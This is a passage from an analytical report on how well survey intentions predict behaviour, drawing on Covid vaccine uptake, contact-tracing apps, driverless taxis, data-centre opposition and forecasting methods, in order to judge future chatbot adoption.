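| Siegler and colleagues, late 2020 to spring 2021 | 54% | 32% (with "no") | 32% (with "unsure") |

KFF's figure for refusers comes from 168 people and has a margin of error of ten points. It combines those who would "definitely not" get vaccinated with those who would do so only if required.

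The North Carolina vaccination rates are too high because Enwezor and colleagues excluded unvaccinated people who stopped answering the daily survey. They excluded 746 of the 4,810 participants who had not said yes. If all 746 stayed unvaccinated, the group's vaccination rate falls from 71% to 60%. They also conclude that intent "did not correlate" with uptake, but their figures contradict this.

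Siegler and colleagues' rates, by contrast, are low because many participants were not yet eligible. Among hesitant participants who were eligible, 51% had received a dose. Among participants aged 65 and over, who had early access, 73% of the hesitant and 91% of the willing had received one. Blood tests supported participants' reports of vaccination. Of 650 who said they had been fully vaccinated, 638 had the expected antibodies.

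People with stronger intentions to get vaccinated were more likely to do so, but more people got vaccinated than had said they would. Willingness was also more stable than hesitancy. In *Longitudinal changes in COVID-19 vaccination intent among South African adults*, 87% of willing people were still willing a few months later, but only 31% of hesitant people were still hesitant.

Some of this apparent softening may be survey error. *Social Patterning and Stability of Intention to Accept a COVID-19 Vaccine* asked people in Scotland twice before any vaccine was available. Of the 54 who had said "definitely not", 13 later said they would accept one, while only 20 of the 904 who had said "definitely" later refused. If 2% of those 904 had ticked the wrong box, they would have added 18 false refusers to a group of about 50, and most of the 18 would have seemed to change their minds the next time.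 Such errors could explain much of the movement among firm refusers, but not why half of those who were waiting got vaccinated.

### Why people changed their minds

By June 2021, 21% of American adults had received a dose after being reluctant in January. When KFF asked what had persuaded them, about a quarter described seeing other people get vaccinated without side effects. Another 11% mentioned advice from a doctor and 8% pressure from friends and family. These causes can overlap, since a vaccinated relative who urges someone to get a dose is also evidence that the vaccine is safe.

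Seeing other people's experiences could also put someone off vaccination. About 6% of adults had been willing or waiting in January, but by June would get vaccinated only if required or not at all. Many of them mentioned side effects, including ones their relatives had experienced.

Few of the people KFF interviewed mentioned rules, but most American mandates came later that year. European evidence on the effect of rules is better. In 2021 France, Italy and Germany began requiring a Covid certificate, which showed vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test, at places such as restaurants. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* estimates what uptake would have been without the certificates.

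| Population with at least one dose | When announced | End of 2021 | Estimate without certificates | Attributed to certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 53.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% | 13.0 points |
| Italy | 61.6% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 9.7 points |
| Germany | 62.5% | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 points |

In each country, certificates account for just over half of the rise after the announcement. The result depends on how well the researchers modelled a year without certificates, and the German effect could be as small as 2.6 points.

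The American evidence is mixed. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* associates state mandates with a rise in vaccination of 3 to 6 percentage points from a base of 84% to 88%, so the mandates may have led between a fifth and a half of the unvaccinated workers to get vaccinated. But *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up* (Fitzgerald, 2024) notes that an earlier analysis of state mandates found no effect on first vaccinations. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* concludes that executive orders banning proof-of-vaccination rules increased vaccination. The French certificate affected almost anyone who wanted to eat out, whereas many American mandates covered particular jobs, which may explain some of the difference between the French and American results.

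A requirement also changes the choice the poll asked about. Someone who tells a pollster she would refuse a vaccine has not said whether she would give up her job to avoid it. If she then gets vaccinated under a mandate, that is poor evidence that she approves of the vaccine, just as required use of AI at work is poor evidence that workers approve of AI. Even before most mandates, KFF found that vaccinated people who had wanted to wait in January were less enthusiastic than those who had wanted the vaccine as soon as possible. In the first group, 14% described feeling relieved, compared with 29% in the second, though hardly anyone in either group was unhappy about being vaccinated.

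### Contact-tracing apps

A contact-tracing app uses Bluetooth signals to record which other users' phones have been nearby. When a user reports a positive test, the app alerts people who were close for long enough to catch the virus and asks them to isolate.

Altmann, Milsom and colleagues (2020), in *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, described a contact-tracing app to 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States in March and April 2020, when none of the five countries had one. Overall, 74.8% said they would probably or definitely install it, and support was at least 68% in every country. If phone companies installed the app automatically, 67.7% said they would keep it.

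France launched its app, StopCovid, that June. *Contact tracing apps for the COVID-19 pandemic*, a literature review, reports 1.9 million downloads, equal to about 3% of the population. Within three weeks, 460,000 people had uninstalled the app and another 24,000 had deactivated it, which left about 1.4 million, or 2%.

Other countries did better. Germany's app had about 18 million downloads in its first 100 days, or 22 for every 100 residents. In England and Wales, about 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used the app regularly in late 2020. The United States never had a national app. State governments decided whether to offer one, so many Americans who were willing to use an app had none to install.

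Download counts overstate use even if nobody uninstalls the app, because people download it again when they change phones and some never switch it on. In Singapore, which the five-country survey did not cover, about 20% of the population had downloaded the app but only 16% were active users.

Surveys closer to the launch, or with less encouraging questions, found much less willingness. In *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, Blom, Wenz and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,276 German adults in the week the country's app came out. They estimated that 81% of adults under 78 were able to install it, but only 35% were both able and willing. *Early Acceptability of a Mobile App for Contact Tracing* found that 19% of French respondents supported an app and 50% were reluctant. The literature review also cites an American poll in which half of respondents said they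 would use one, but only 17% said they definitely would.

The online sample does not seem to explain why Altmann and colleagues' figure was so high. They repeated the German survey with people recruited at random offline and got almost the same result. Their comprehension check probably contributed more. Of the 10,308 people who agreed to take part, only 6,166 passed it and began the main questionnaire, and in the German repeat, people who answered the check incorrectly were less willing to install the app. But if nobody who left at that stage had been willing, the overall figure would still have been about 45%:

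0.748 × 6,166 ÷ 10,308 ≈ 45%

Timing and wording probably explain much of the remaining gap. When the survey ran, the first wave was near its peak in Italy, and the British version told people that the app might stop the epidemic entirely if enough of them used it. Altmann and colleagues warned that willingness could fade as the crisis eased, and that many people would never hear about the real app or would not take the time to find it.

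### Why a yes meant more for vaccines

Effort alone cannot explain why willing people got vaccinated but did not install the app. A vaccination meant an appointment, a journey and often a sore arm, while the app took a few minutes to install.

The benefits were very different, however. A vaccine protects the person who takes it even if nobody else does. A contact-tracing app can detect an encounter only if both people use it. If a share *p* of the population uses the app and people mix at random, it covers *p*² of encounters:

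| Share using the app | Encounters covered |
|---|---|
| 75%, as in the five-country survey | 56% |
| 28%, as in England and Wales | 8% |
| 3%, as in France soon after launch | 0.1% |

The app people said they would install would have covered more than half of their encounters, but the one released in France covered about one in a thousand. The French app had sent 14 alerts by the time of the literature review. Someone who had sincerely promised to install it could reasonably decide that it was useless until more people joined. Parents also bid more for a chatbot when more peers used it, but most teenagers were already using AI, whereas the French app started with almost no users.

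An alert could also keep the person who received it at home for two weeks. The main benefit went to others, and 68% of Altmann and colleagues' respondents gave protecting family and friends as a reason to install the app. People can endorse that aim in a survey without giving anything up, and doing so makes them look considerate. They didn't then have to install the app, as there was no appointment to keep and employers usually didn't ask for proof.

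The two cases suggest that people who say they will refuse are most likely to relent when their objection is about something other people's experience can settle, such as safety, or when refusing starts to make their lives harder. People who say they are willing are most likely not to follow through when the benefit is small or depends on others, and nothing prompts them to act. Neither pattern is a general rule about whether people do what they say, since those who said they would have a first vaccine dose very reliably did.

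### Firm refusers and later boosters

People who were waiting to see how the vaccine worked changed their minds far more than firm refusers did. KFF found that the share of American adults who wanted to "wait and see" fell from 39% in December 2020 to 31% in January 2021 and 12% in May. The share who would "definitely not" get vaccinated fell from 15% in December to 13% in January and was still 13% in May.

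That share stayed steady, but some of the people in it changed. In January about a fifth of adults said they would refuse or would get vaccinated only if required. By June most of them were still unvaccinated, but 24% had received a dose, so about 5% of all adults had left the group. Another 6% had joined it from among those who had been willing or waiting, almost exactly replacing those who left.

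*Behavioral and social drivers of COVID-19 vaccination initiation in the US* (Abad, Bonner and colleagues, 2024) followed adults who were still unvaccinated in spring 2021. By autumn, 65% had received a dose and 15% said they definitely would not get one. Some of those vaccinated had only been waiting to become eligible.

In at least one group, even people with ordinary hesitancy mostly stayed unvaccinated. *Association of initial COVID‐19 vaccine hesitancy with subsequent vaccination* followed pregnant women and new mothers for three to six months. Only 10% of the hesitant got vaccinated, compared with 80% of the others. The first large vaccine trials had excluded pregnant women, who therefore had to wait longer for evidence that applied to them. That fits the explanation based on visible safety, but it also means a vaccine's success among other people may not reassure someone who thinks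 her own risk is different.

That explanation fits later boosters less well. By May 2023 Americans had received more than 670 million doses, so they had seen far more of the vaccines' effects than in early 2021. Yet only 17% of the population had taken the updated booster, which had been available since September 2022. USAFacts' *Which vaccines are recommended for American adults?* puts uptake of later doses at 20% of adults by mid-February 2024 and 23% a year later. Seeing that the vaccines were safe was evidently not enough to persuade most people to take another dose once they saw less benefit in it and fewer institutions required it.

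Stated willingness was also a less reliable guide to uptake for boosters than for first doses, and in this respect boosters were more like the apps. In spring 2023 the CDC surveyed adults who had completed their original vaccinations. About 37% said they had received the updated booster, and another 10% said they definitely would, although most of this second group had already had about six months to get it.

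Americans who do not use chatbots are closer to the people who refused Covid-19 vaccines in late 2021 than to those who refused them in 2020. When Pew asked them in February 2026 whether they would start within a year, chatbots had been popular for more than three years, so nonusers had had plenty of time to watch other people use them. Their refusals are therefore probably firmer than if chatbots were untried, although an employer's requirement could still override them.

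## Driverless taxis and data centres

Someone who dislikes chatbots can choose not to use one, but a state agency or local council often decides whether to allow driverless taxis and data centres before any individual can accept or refuse them. Supermarkets played a similar role with GM food, but agencies and councils are public bodies, so people can influence them by voting as well as by what they buy.

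### Fear of driverless cars and growth in rides

AAA, an American motoring organisation, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reports that the share who would be afraid rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018. The news site Teslarati gives the share as 54% in 2021, 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that in 2025 six in ten drivers were afraid and 13% would trust such a vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier.

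Fear was therefore higher in 2025 than in 2021, yet driverless taxis were carrying far more passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, more than tripled its annual rides to 15 million in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). By February 2026 it was providing over 400,000 rides a week. In September it began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands of people had signed up for access (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By the end of October it served 15 American cities.

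The two trends are compatible because Waymo needs only a small minority of people to ride, so it can keep finding passengers for years even if most Americans remain afraid of its cars. The United States has roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so the 13% who would trust a self-driving vehicle number about 31 million. If 400,000 of them, about one in 80, took one ride a week, they would account for all of Waymo's rides in February.

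The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) provides better evidence on the trend in attitudes. It uses probability samples of about 2,000 drivers a year. Comfort with driverless taxis declined over the period while comfort with driverless trains rose, so drivers were not simply turning against automation. Both early and late in the period, 316 drivers said how much automation they would want in their own car. About 35% of them chose a lower level the second time, and 23% chose a higher one.

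These questions do not quite match the service Waymo sells. The survey asked about taxis that can drive themselves "anywhere at any time", but Waymo's cars operate only in areas the company has prepared for. The analysis also left out people without a driving licence, who have more reason than most to want a taxi.

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, while more of them considered using it. Interest in using the service matches ridership more closely than opinion of the company does, so a forecaster should give that interest more weight.

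Ride counts also have faults, because they depend on how many cars a company runs and where. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses monthly figures published by California's regulator. Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than at its previous peak in April. Between those two months, rides fell after the company stopped using freeways for more than two months, a drop that could have happened without passengers becoming any more nervous.

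Growth may also be harder to sustain than it looks from the annual totals. From July to September, Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. In February, Waymo's co-chief executive predicted more than a million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). If California stayed at its September rate, other states would have to supply about 643,000 rides a week to reach a million.

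Waymo's higher fares are some evidence that passengers value the service. The Daily Upside's *Robotaxis break through rider resistance as operators vie for dominance* cites a comparison from summer 2025 in which a typical Waymo ride cost 41% more than one from a rival. But fares may not cover Waymo's costs. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, although Alphabet does not publish separate figures for Waymo. Passengers who pay today's fares might not pay enough to keep the service going without investors' money.

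### How many people have taken a ride

Surveys from early 2026 differ on how many Americans have been in a driverless car. Pew found 5% (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*), Batur and Pendyala found 7% in a survey of 8,567 adults (*America meets the self-driving car*), and Gallup estimated about one in ten (cited in Gizmodo's *Most Americans believe driverless cars are coming for everyone else*).

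The highest figure, one in ten adults, seems too high given Waymo's own ride count. One in ten adults is about 27 million people, but Waymo had provided only a little over 20 million rides in its whole history by February 2026, and many passengers ride repeatedly. The comparison is rough because several people can share a car and other companies have also carried passengers. Even Pew's 5%, or 13.5 million adults, would mean only about one and a half Waymo rides per person. Some respondents probably counted trips in ordinary cars with automated steering, which a human still has to supervise.

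Far more people are also open to trying a driverless taxi than have used one. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) reports that 56% of Americans thought they were unlikely to try one if it was available, which leaves up to 44% who were at least open to it. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo already operated, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used such a service. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo covered only part of the county and Marist's sample was national. Still, the gap resembles the one for contact-tracing apps, since people who are mildly curious about a driverless taxi need not order one.

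### Comparing riders with non-riders

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one. Batur and Pendyala, who also included people who were "somewhat comfortable", found that 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders would feel comfortable riding alone.

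As with chatbots, comfort may lead to use rather than the other way round. This self-selection can produce a large gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 people are comfortable with driverless cars before any of them has been in one. Then 50 of those 250 take a ride, as do 20 of the other 750, perhaps because a friend ordered the car. Even if nobody changes their mind, about 71% of riders are comfortable with the cars, compared with 22% of non-riders.

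| | Comfortable | Not comfortable | Total | Share comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a ride | 50 | 20 | 70 | 71% |
| Did not | 200 | 730 | 930 | 22% |
| Everyone | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | 25% |

Riding has no effect on comfort in this example, yet the results almost exactly match Batur and Pendyala's, including the 7% who have ridden and the quarter of all adults who are comfortable. Batur and Pendyala call experience the strongest predictor of comfort, which could be true even if riding made nobody more comfortable.

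Riders certainly differed from other people before they rode. In the same survey, 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had been in a driverless car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The figure was 18.1% for people with graduate degrees and 3.1% for those with some college education or an associate degree. Younger and more educated people were also more comfortable with the cars in general. Adjusting for age and education would help, but it could not remove differences in curiosity or caution that the survey did not measure.

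Comparing places avoids some of this problem, because people rarely decide where to live based on whether driverless taxis operate there. InsideEVs, a website about electric vehicles, reports a survey that asked women whether driverless technology worried them more than the risk of harassment or assault by a human driver. Inside Waymo's service areas, 56% said it did, compared with 69% elsewhere. But Waymo chose those areas and may have started with cities where people were already keen on new technology.

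San Francisco residents, who have seen self-driving cars for years, view them fairly favourably. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called the cars a good thing, 39% had mixed feelings and 18% reacted negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. Familiarity may have contributed, but a single poll cannot show how opinion changed. To measure the effect of riding, researchers could offer free rides to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and later survey both halves.

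Even if riding does make people more comfortable, it would not do much to national opinion soon. Suppose the whole 51-point gap between riders and non-riders were an effect of riding. Doubling the share of riders from 7% to 14% would then raise comfort among all adults by:

0.07 × 51 ≈ 3.6 points

Riding in driverless taxis also doesn't seem to change whether people think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents thought they should, and riders were as likely to think so as everyone else. A city's passenger numbers are therefore poor evidence that its residents want officials to stop supervising the cars.

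### States and cities that opened or held back

Arizona let companies operate cars with nobody at the wheel in March 2018, shortly before an AAA survey found that 73% of US drivers would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. Later that March, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix suburb of Tempe. The governor suspended Uber's testing, but Waymo continued, and in 2020 it opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area. Texas had barred cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles in 2017.

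In California, too, the state government makes the main decisions about driverless taxis. In August 2023 its utilities regulator voted three to one to let Waymo and its competitor Cruise charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, partly because stalled cars had got in the way of fire engines. Two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle, and the state suspended the company's driverless permits. In August 2026 the regulator approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego.

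New York State law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later because it lacked support in the legislature. Boston city councillors proposed in 2025 that every driverless taxi carry a human safety operator, which would remove most of the savings from automation. Waymo also progresses much more slowly where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis, according to Claims Journal.

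The power of affected workers probably explains this pattern better than public fear does. Bishop reports that discomfort with driverless cars extends across regions of the country, so Arizona did not open because its people were unusually relaxed. Taxi drivers campaigned against Hochul's plan, and labour unions supported the Boston proposal. They have some reason for concern. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes data showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, though other market changes could have contributed.

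Consumer use could not have predicted the first permissions either, because nobody could take a paid driverless ride until a state allowed it. Use is more informative about later expansions, when officials can examine a record of trips and collisions. London may provide another test, as Waymo plans to operate there. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reports that 73% of Britons are uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of the eight countries. The American record suggests that a launch can go ahead despite this unease if the government wants one.

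### Opposition to data centres among people who use AI

Data centres house the computers that run chatbots and other online services. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 US citizens from February and March 2026. In the survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area (31% strongly), 21% supported them and 30% were neutral.

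In the same survey, 67% of respondents had used AI at least a few times in the past month, so at least 16% must have both used AI and opposed a data centre nearby. That is about a third of the opponents, and the true share could be much higher.

Ipsos found a similar combination of rising use and opposition. The share of Americans who use AI tools "often" rose from 17% in autumn 2025 to 24% in 2026, but in a June poll 44% opposed new data centres in the United States. Ipsos describes the 44% as strong opponents only in one place and as strong and moderate opponents together in another, so the strength of their opposition is unclear. The question covered the whole country, which suggests that people do not only oppose data centres near their homes.

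People can use chatbots and oppose a local data centre without being inconsistent. In an invented example, a woman values a chatbot at $20 a month and expects a nearby data centre to add $8 a month to her electricity bill and save her $3 a month in local taxes. If the company builds it in another state, her chatbot works just as well and she avoids a net loss of $5 a month. Her chatbot use reveals that she wants the service, even though she votes against bearing this part of its cost.

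Voting, signing a petition and speaking at a planning meeting are all behaviour, so they count as revealed preferences just as purchases do. Some, such as waiting three hours to speak against a rezoning, also take much more effort than answering a survey. But the people who attend planning meetings are not a random sample of residents, and a vote for a candidate covers many issues at once.

### Objections to AI and objections to the building

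A person may oppose a data centre because she dislikes AI, or because she expects higher power bills, heavy water use or constant noise from cooling equipment. Whatever her reason, she would give the same answer to a survey question about building one nearby.

Other results suggest that people expect little local benefit. Only 14% of Annenberg's respondents thought AI would have a positive effect on household utility costs. In an Ipsos poll in May, 27% agreed that AI data centres would contribute significantly to growth and jobs in their community. This doubt is reasonable, because a data centre, once built, employs few people for its size.

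Some of the complaints predate the current worry about AI. Residents of Chandler, Arizona, spent years complaining about noise from a data centre, and the city restricted new ones in 2022, just after ChatGPT was released. They would presumably have objected to the same noise from a factory.

In nearby Tucson, water was a major objection to a proposal called Project Blue. After the city turned it down in 2025, the developer switched to a cooling system that needed much less water. Opponents kept campaigning but focused more on electricity. This suggests that water was not their only reason for opposing the project, but it does not show that AI was the underlying one.

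State laws may help to separate the motives for opposing data centres. In 2025 Oregon told its utility regulator to put data centres in their own class of customer, so that households would not pay for the power lines and plants that data centres need. Texas passed a law that makes large new users contribute to the cost of their grid connections. Where people trust such laws to work, opposition should soften if power bills are the main objection, but stay about the same if people object to AI itself. A pollster could test this more quickly by describing the same building to respondents, at random, as an "AI data centre" or a "data centre", with or without a guarantee on bills.

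### Withdrawn projects, moratoria and elections

Local opposition has stopped some data centres and only delayed or moved others, as these cases from 2025 illustrate.

| Place | Local decision | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|
| Tucson, Arizona | In August the council unanimously refused to annex the site. | The developer continued on land outside the city. |
| Indianapolis, Indiana | In September Google withdrew its request just before a council vote. | The project stopped at that site. |
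| Saline Township, Michigan | In September the board voted against rezoning farmland. | The developer sued, the township settled, and the project went ahead. |
| Caledonia, Wisconsin | In October Microsoft dropped its plan after residents objected. | Microsoft began looking for another site in the region. |
| Chandler, Arizona | In December the council unanimously rejected a rezoning. | The project stopped at that site. |

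Some governments have tried to halt construction more generally. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents protested against a project whose developer would not name its backer. In early 2026 legislators in several states, including New York, introduced bills to pause new data centres statewide. A bill is much weaker evidence than a law, since a single legislator can introduce one to please constituents without expecting it to pass.

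Voters have also punished officials. In November 2025 two Democrats won seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, each with more than 60% of the vote. They had campaigned against rising bills and criticised the commission's treatment of data centres. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, John McAuliff made them a central issue of his campaign and defeated a Republican member of the House of Delegates.

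Neither result directly measures opinion of data centres, let alone of AI. Democrats did well across the country that day, and an expensive nuclear plant had also raised Georgians' bills. The Georgia vote is best read as evidence of anger about electricity prices, which many voters thought data centres had pushed up.

### When opposition prevailed and when it did not

In the cases that local officials decided, stated opposition was a much better guide to the outcome than chatbot use, since the growth of AI use alone would have suggested that councils would welcome data centres. But the cases don't show how often opposition succeeds, because these disputes made the news when people fought over them, and developers have built many other data centres with little resistance. Most of the cases also came before the 2026 polls, so they are evidence that local decisions have matched public opinion,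 but they don't test how well those polls predict decisions.

Residents of Tucson and Saline Township persuaded their local officials, but higher authorities and money limited what opponents could achieve. In December 2025, four months after Tucson rejected Project Blue, Arizona's utility regulator approved a contract to supply the project with power. Saline Township's board settled partly because a small township could not easily afford a long lawsuit, and the settlement included millions of dollars for local causes.

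Driverless taxis were easier to introduce than data centres because states usually had the final say over them from the start. Their benefits are also visible locally, since passengers live in the city where the cars run, whereas a data centre's neighbours put up with the building while its users may be anywhere. Someone afraid of riding in a driverless car can order a taxi with a driver. Someone worried about a data centre's effect on her power bill has no such option, so she has more reason to take the matter to her council.

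Companies have continued to invest heavily despite the opposition. Hong reports that Alphabet's capital spending rose from $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later, most of it on technical infrastructure such as servers and data centres. So far, local opposition has affected where companies build more than how much they build. A forecaster would learn more from a poll of the county where a project is planned, and a list of who must approve the project, than from a national average.

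## How forecasters can combine surveys with usage data

People's stated intentions predicted fairly well who would get a first Covid-19 vaccination, but poorly how many would install a contact-tracing app. Psychologists and market researchers have compared intentions with later behaviour in hundreds of other studies. Their results help forecasters judge how far to trust stated intentions and how to correct them using records of actual behaviour.

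### How well intentions predict behaviour

In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier reviews covering 422 studies. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that the average correlation between people's intentions and their later behaviour was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Intentions also predicted behaviour better than attitudes, social pressure or personality did.

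That is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but a forecaster cannot infer from it how many people will act. Suppose 50 of 100 people say they intend to use a product and 50 say they do not. In all three outcomes in this table, the correlation between intention and use is about 0.53.

| | Users among the 50 who intended to | Users among the 50 who did not | Total users |
|---|---|---|---|
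| Errors in both directions | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Intentions too optimistic | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Intentions too pessimistic | 50 | 28 | 78 |

The correlation between intention and behavior reflects how much more likely people who say they will act are to do so than people who say they won't, so it can be the same whether 22 people act or 78. Fewer people used contact-tracing apps than said they would, while more people got vaccinated than said they would. To estimate the number of users from stated intentions, a forecaster also needs to know whether people overestimated or underestimated their use of similar products, and by how much.

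A correlation is also weak evidence that changing people's intentions will change their behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of untreated people on intention but only about 64% on behaviour, compared with 50% on both if the treatment had no effect. A campaign that made people much keener to try chatbots would therefore probably raise use by less than their new survey answers implied.

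*When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 2007) found that intentions were more closely linked to sales for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for non-durable ones, and over short periods than over long ones. In three field studies, Alexander (2008) found that consumers formed fewer long-term intentions to buy really new products than to buy improved versions of familiar ones. Low intentions for a new technology can therefore mean that people have not thought about it much, rather than that they have decided against it.

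Researchers who study software often use the technology acceptance model, in which people intend to use a system if they find it useful and easy to use. A 2010 review of tests of the model by Turner and colleagues found that it predicted self-reported use better than recorded use. People who have just described a system as useful may also say they use it often, partly to be consistent.

Asking the same people twice can help forecasters. Sheeran and Webb conclude that an intention's stability over time is the best sign that people will carry it out, and they cite one study in which stable intentions still affected behaviour six years later. A non-user who rules out chatbots two years in a row is probably more committed to avoiding them than one who has ruled them out in a single survey.

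### Weighting each answer by past behaviour

Businesses rely heavily on intentions despite these problems. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers’ Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, cites a study in which 70% to 90% of market research firms' clients regularly measured and used them. A common correction is to weight each answer by the share of people who acted on it in the past. Juster (1966), in *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys*, gives the simplest version, which can be written as:

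share who buy = (share who intend to × their purchase rate) + (share who do not × their purchase rate)

In an invented example, 10% of households intend to buy a car this year. Of these, 60% do so, as do 10% of the other households:

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.15

Suppose 15% of households buy a car, and households that had no intention of buying one account for 9 of those 15 percentage points. Juster found the same pattern in real surveys. Households that didn't intend to buy seldom did, but there were so many of them that they made most of the purchases.

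This seems to contradict Sheeran and Webb, who attribute most of the gap between intentions and behaviour to people who intend to act and then don't. The difference is probably due to how many people intend to act. If 70 out of 100 people intend to exercise and half of them don't, 35 people fail to follow through, while at most 30 can exercise without having intended to. Chatbot non-users are more like Juster's households, because far more of them expect not to start than expect to start. The most important assumption in a forecast is therefore how many of the people who don't expect to start will do so anyway.

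Juster saw that a survey of buying intentions could still forecast well if the purchase rate among people with no plan to buy rose and fell with the share of people who had one. A better economy, for instance, might lead more households to plan a purchase and more of the others to make an unplanned one. A survey repeated every year could then detect changes in demand even if it estimated total demand poorly.

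The wording of the question also matters. Juster warned that some people who "definitely plan" to buy mean only that they will if everything works out. He favoured asking people for the probability that they would buy. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002) also concluded, in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, that probabilities are more informative than yes-or-no answers. Pew asked non-users how likely they were to use a chatbot. This wording also allows for unplanned use, but "somewhat likely" may mean a 30% chance to one person and 60% to another.

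Forecasters also cannot assume that each step up a purchase-intention scale adds the same amount to the chance of buying. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, found a straight-line relationship for durable goods such as cars, but a threshold for branded packaged goods. A free chatbot is as easy to try as a new brand of cereal, so its users may not follow the pattern for cars.

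### Do intentions improve on past sales?

A survey is worth its cost only if it improves on a forecast from past sales alone. In *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000) tested this with three sets of data on car sales in France and the United States and one on American mobile phone subscriptions. They measured how far people's stated intentions to buy had differed from actual purchases in one period, then used that error to correct the survey answers for the next. All four versions of this method were more accurate than a simple extrapolation of past sales in every set of data. Averaging the four forecasts gave errors about a third lower than extrapolation did. For French cars, the typical error fell from about 3.3% of sales to 2.3%.

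Of these products, mobile phones in the mid-1990s are the most similar to chatbots, since they were fairly new and spreading fast. However, the extrapolation for phones may have been easy to beat, because the researchers assumed that subscriptions would grow at only half their past rate. That forecast would be too low if growth didn't slow.

The only earlier study to compare purchase intentions with extrapolation from past sales, by Lee, Elango and Schnaars, found that extrapolation was more accurate for cars and houses. Armstrong and colleagues applied each team's methods to the other's data, and each set of data still gave its original result. They suspect that the earlier survey offered too few answer options (yes, no and maybe) or that its sample was unrepresentative. It is therefore plausible, but not settled, that adding intentions to a sales trend improves the forecast.

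Trying a chatbot also meets few of the conditions under which they expect intentions to be useful, such as that the decision is important, that people have a plan, and that new information is unlikely to change it. Few people plan months ahead to open a free website, and a colleague's recommendation could quickly change someone's mind.

### Fitting a diffusion curve

A forecaster can also ignore intentions and fit a curve to past adoption. The best-known model for this is one that Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, published in 1969. In yearly steps, it is:

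new users = (*p* + *q* × *N*/*m*) × (*m* − *N*)

*N* is the share of the population that already uses the technology, and *m* is the ceiling, the share that will eventually use it. Each person in the remaining share, *m* − *N*, has a chance *p* of starting this year because of outside influences such as advertising. Their overall chance of starting rises as more people use the technology, and *q* measures how strongly. If *q* is much larger than *p*, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, speeding up as there are more users to imitate, and slowing again as few people remain to join.

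Early data are a poor guide to the ceiling on adoption because a technology spreading quickly towards a low ceiling can look just like one spreading more slowly towards a high one. Both curves below exactly fit Gottfried and colleagues' figures for the share of US adults using ChatGPT in early 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| ChatGPT users | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
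| Ceiling of 60% (*p* = 0.115, *q* = 0.476) | 23% | 34% | 44% | 51% | 56% | 59% |
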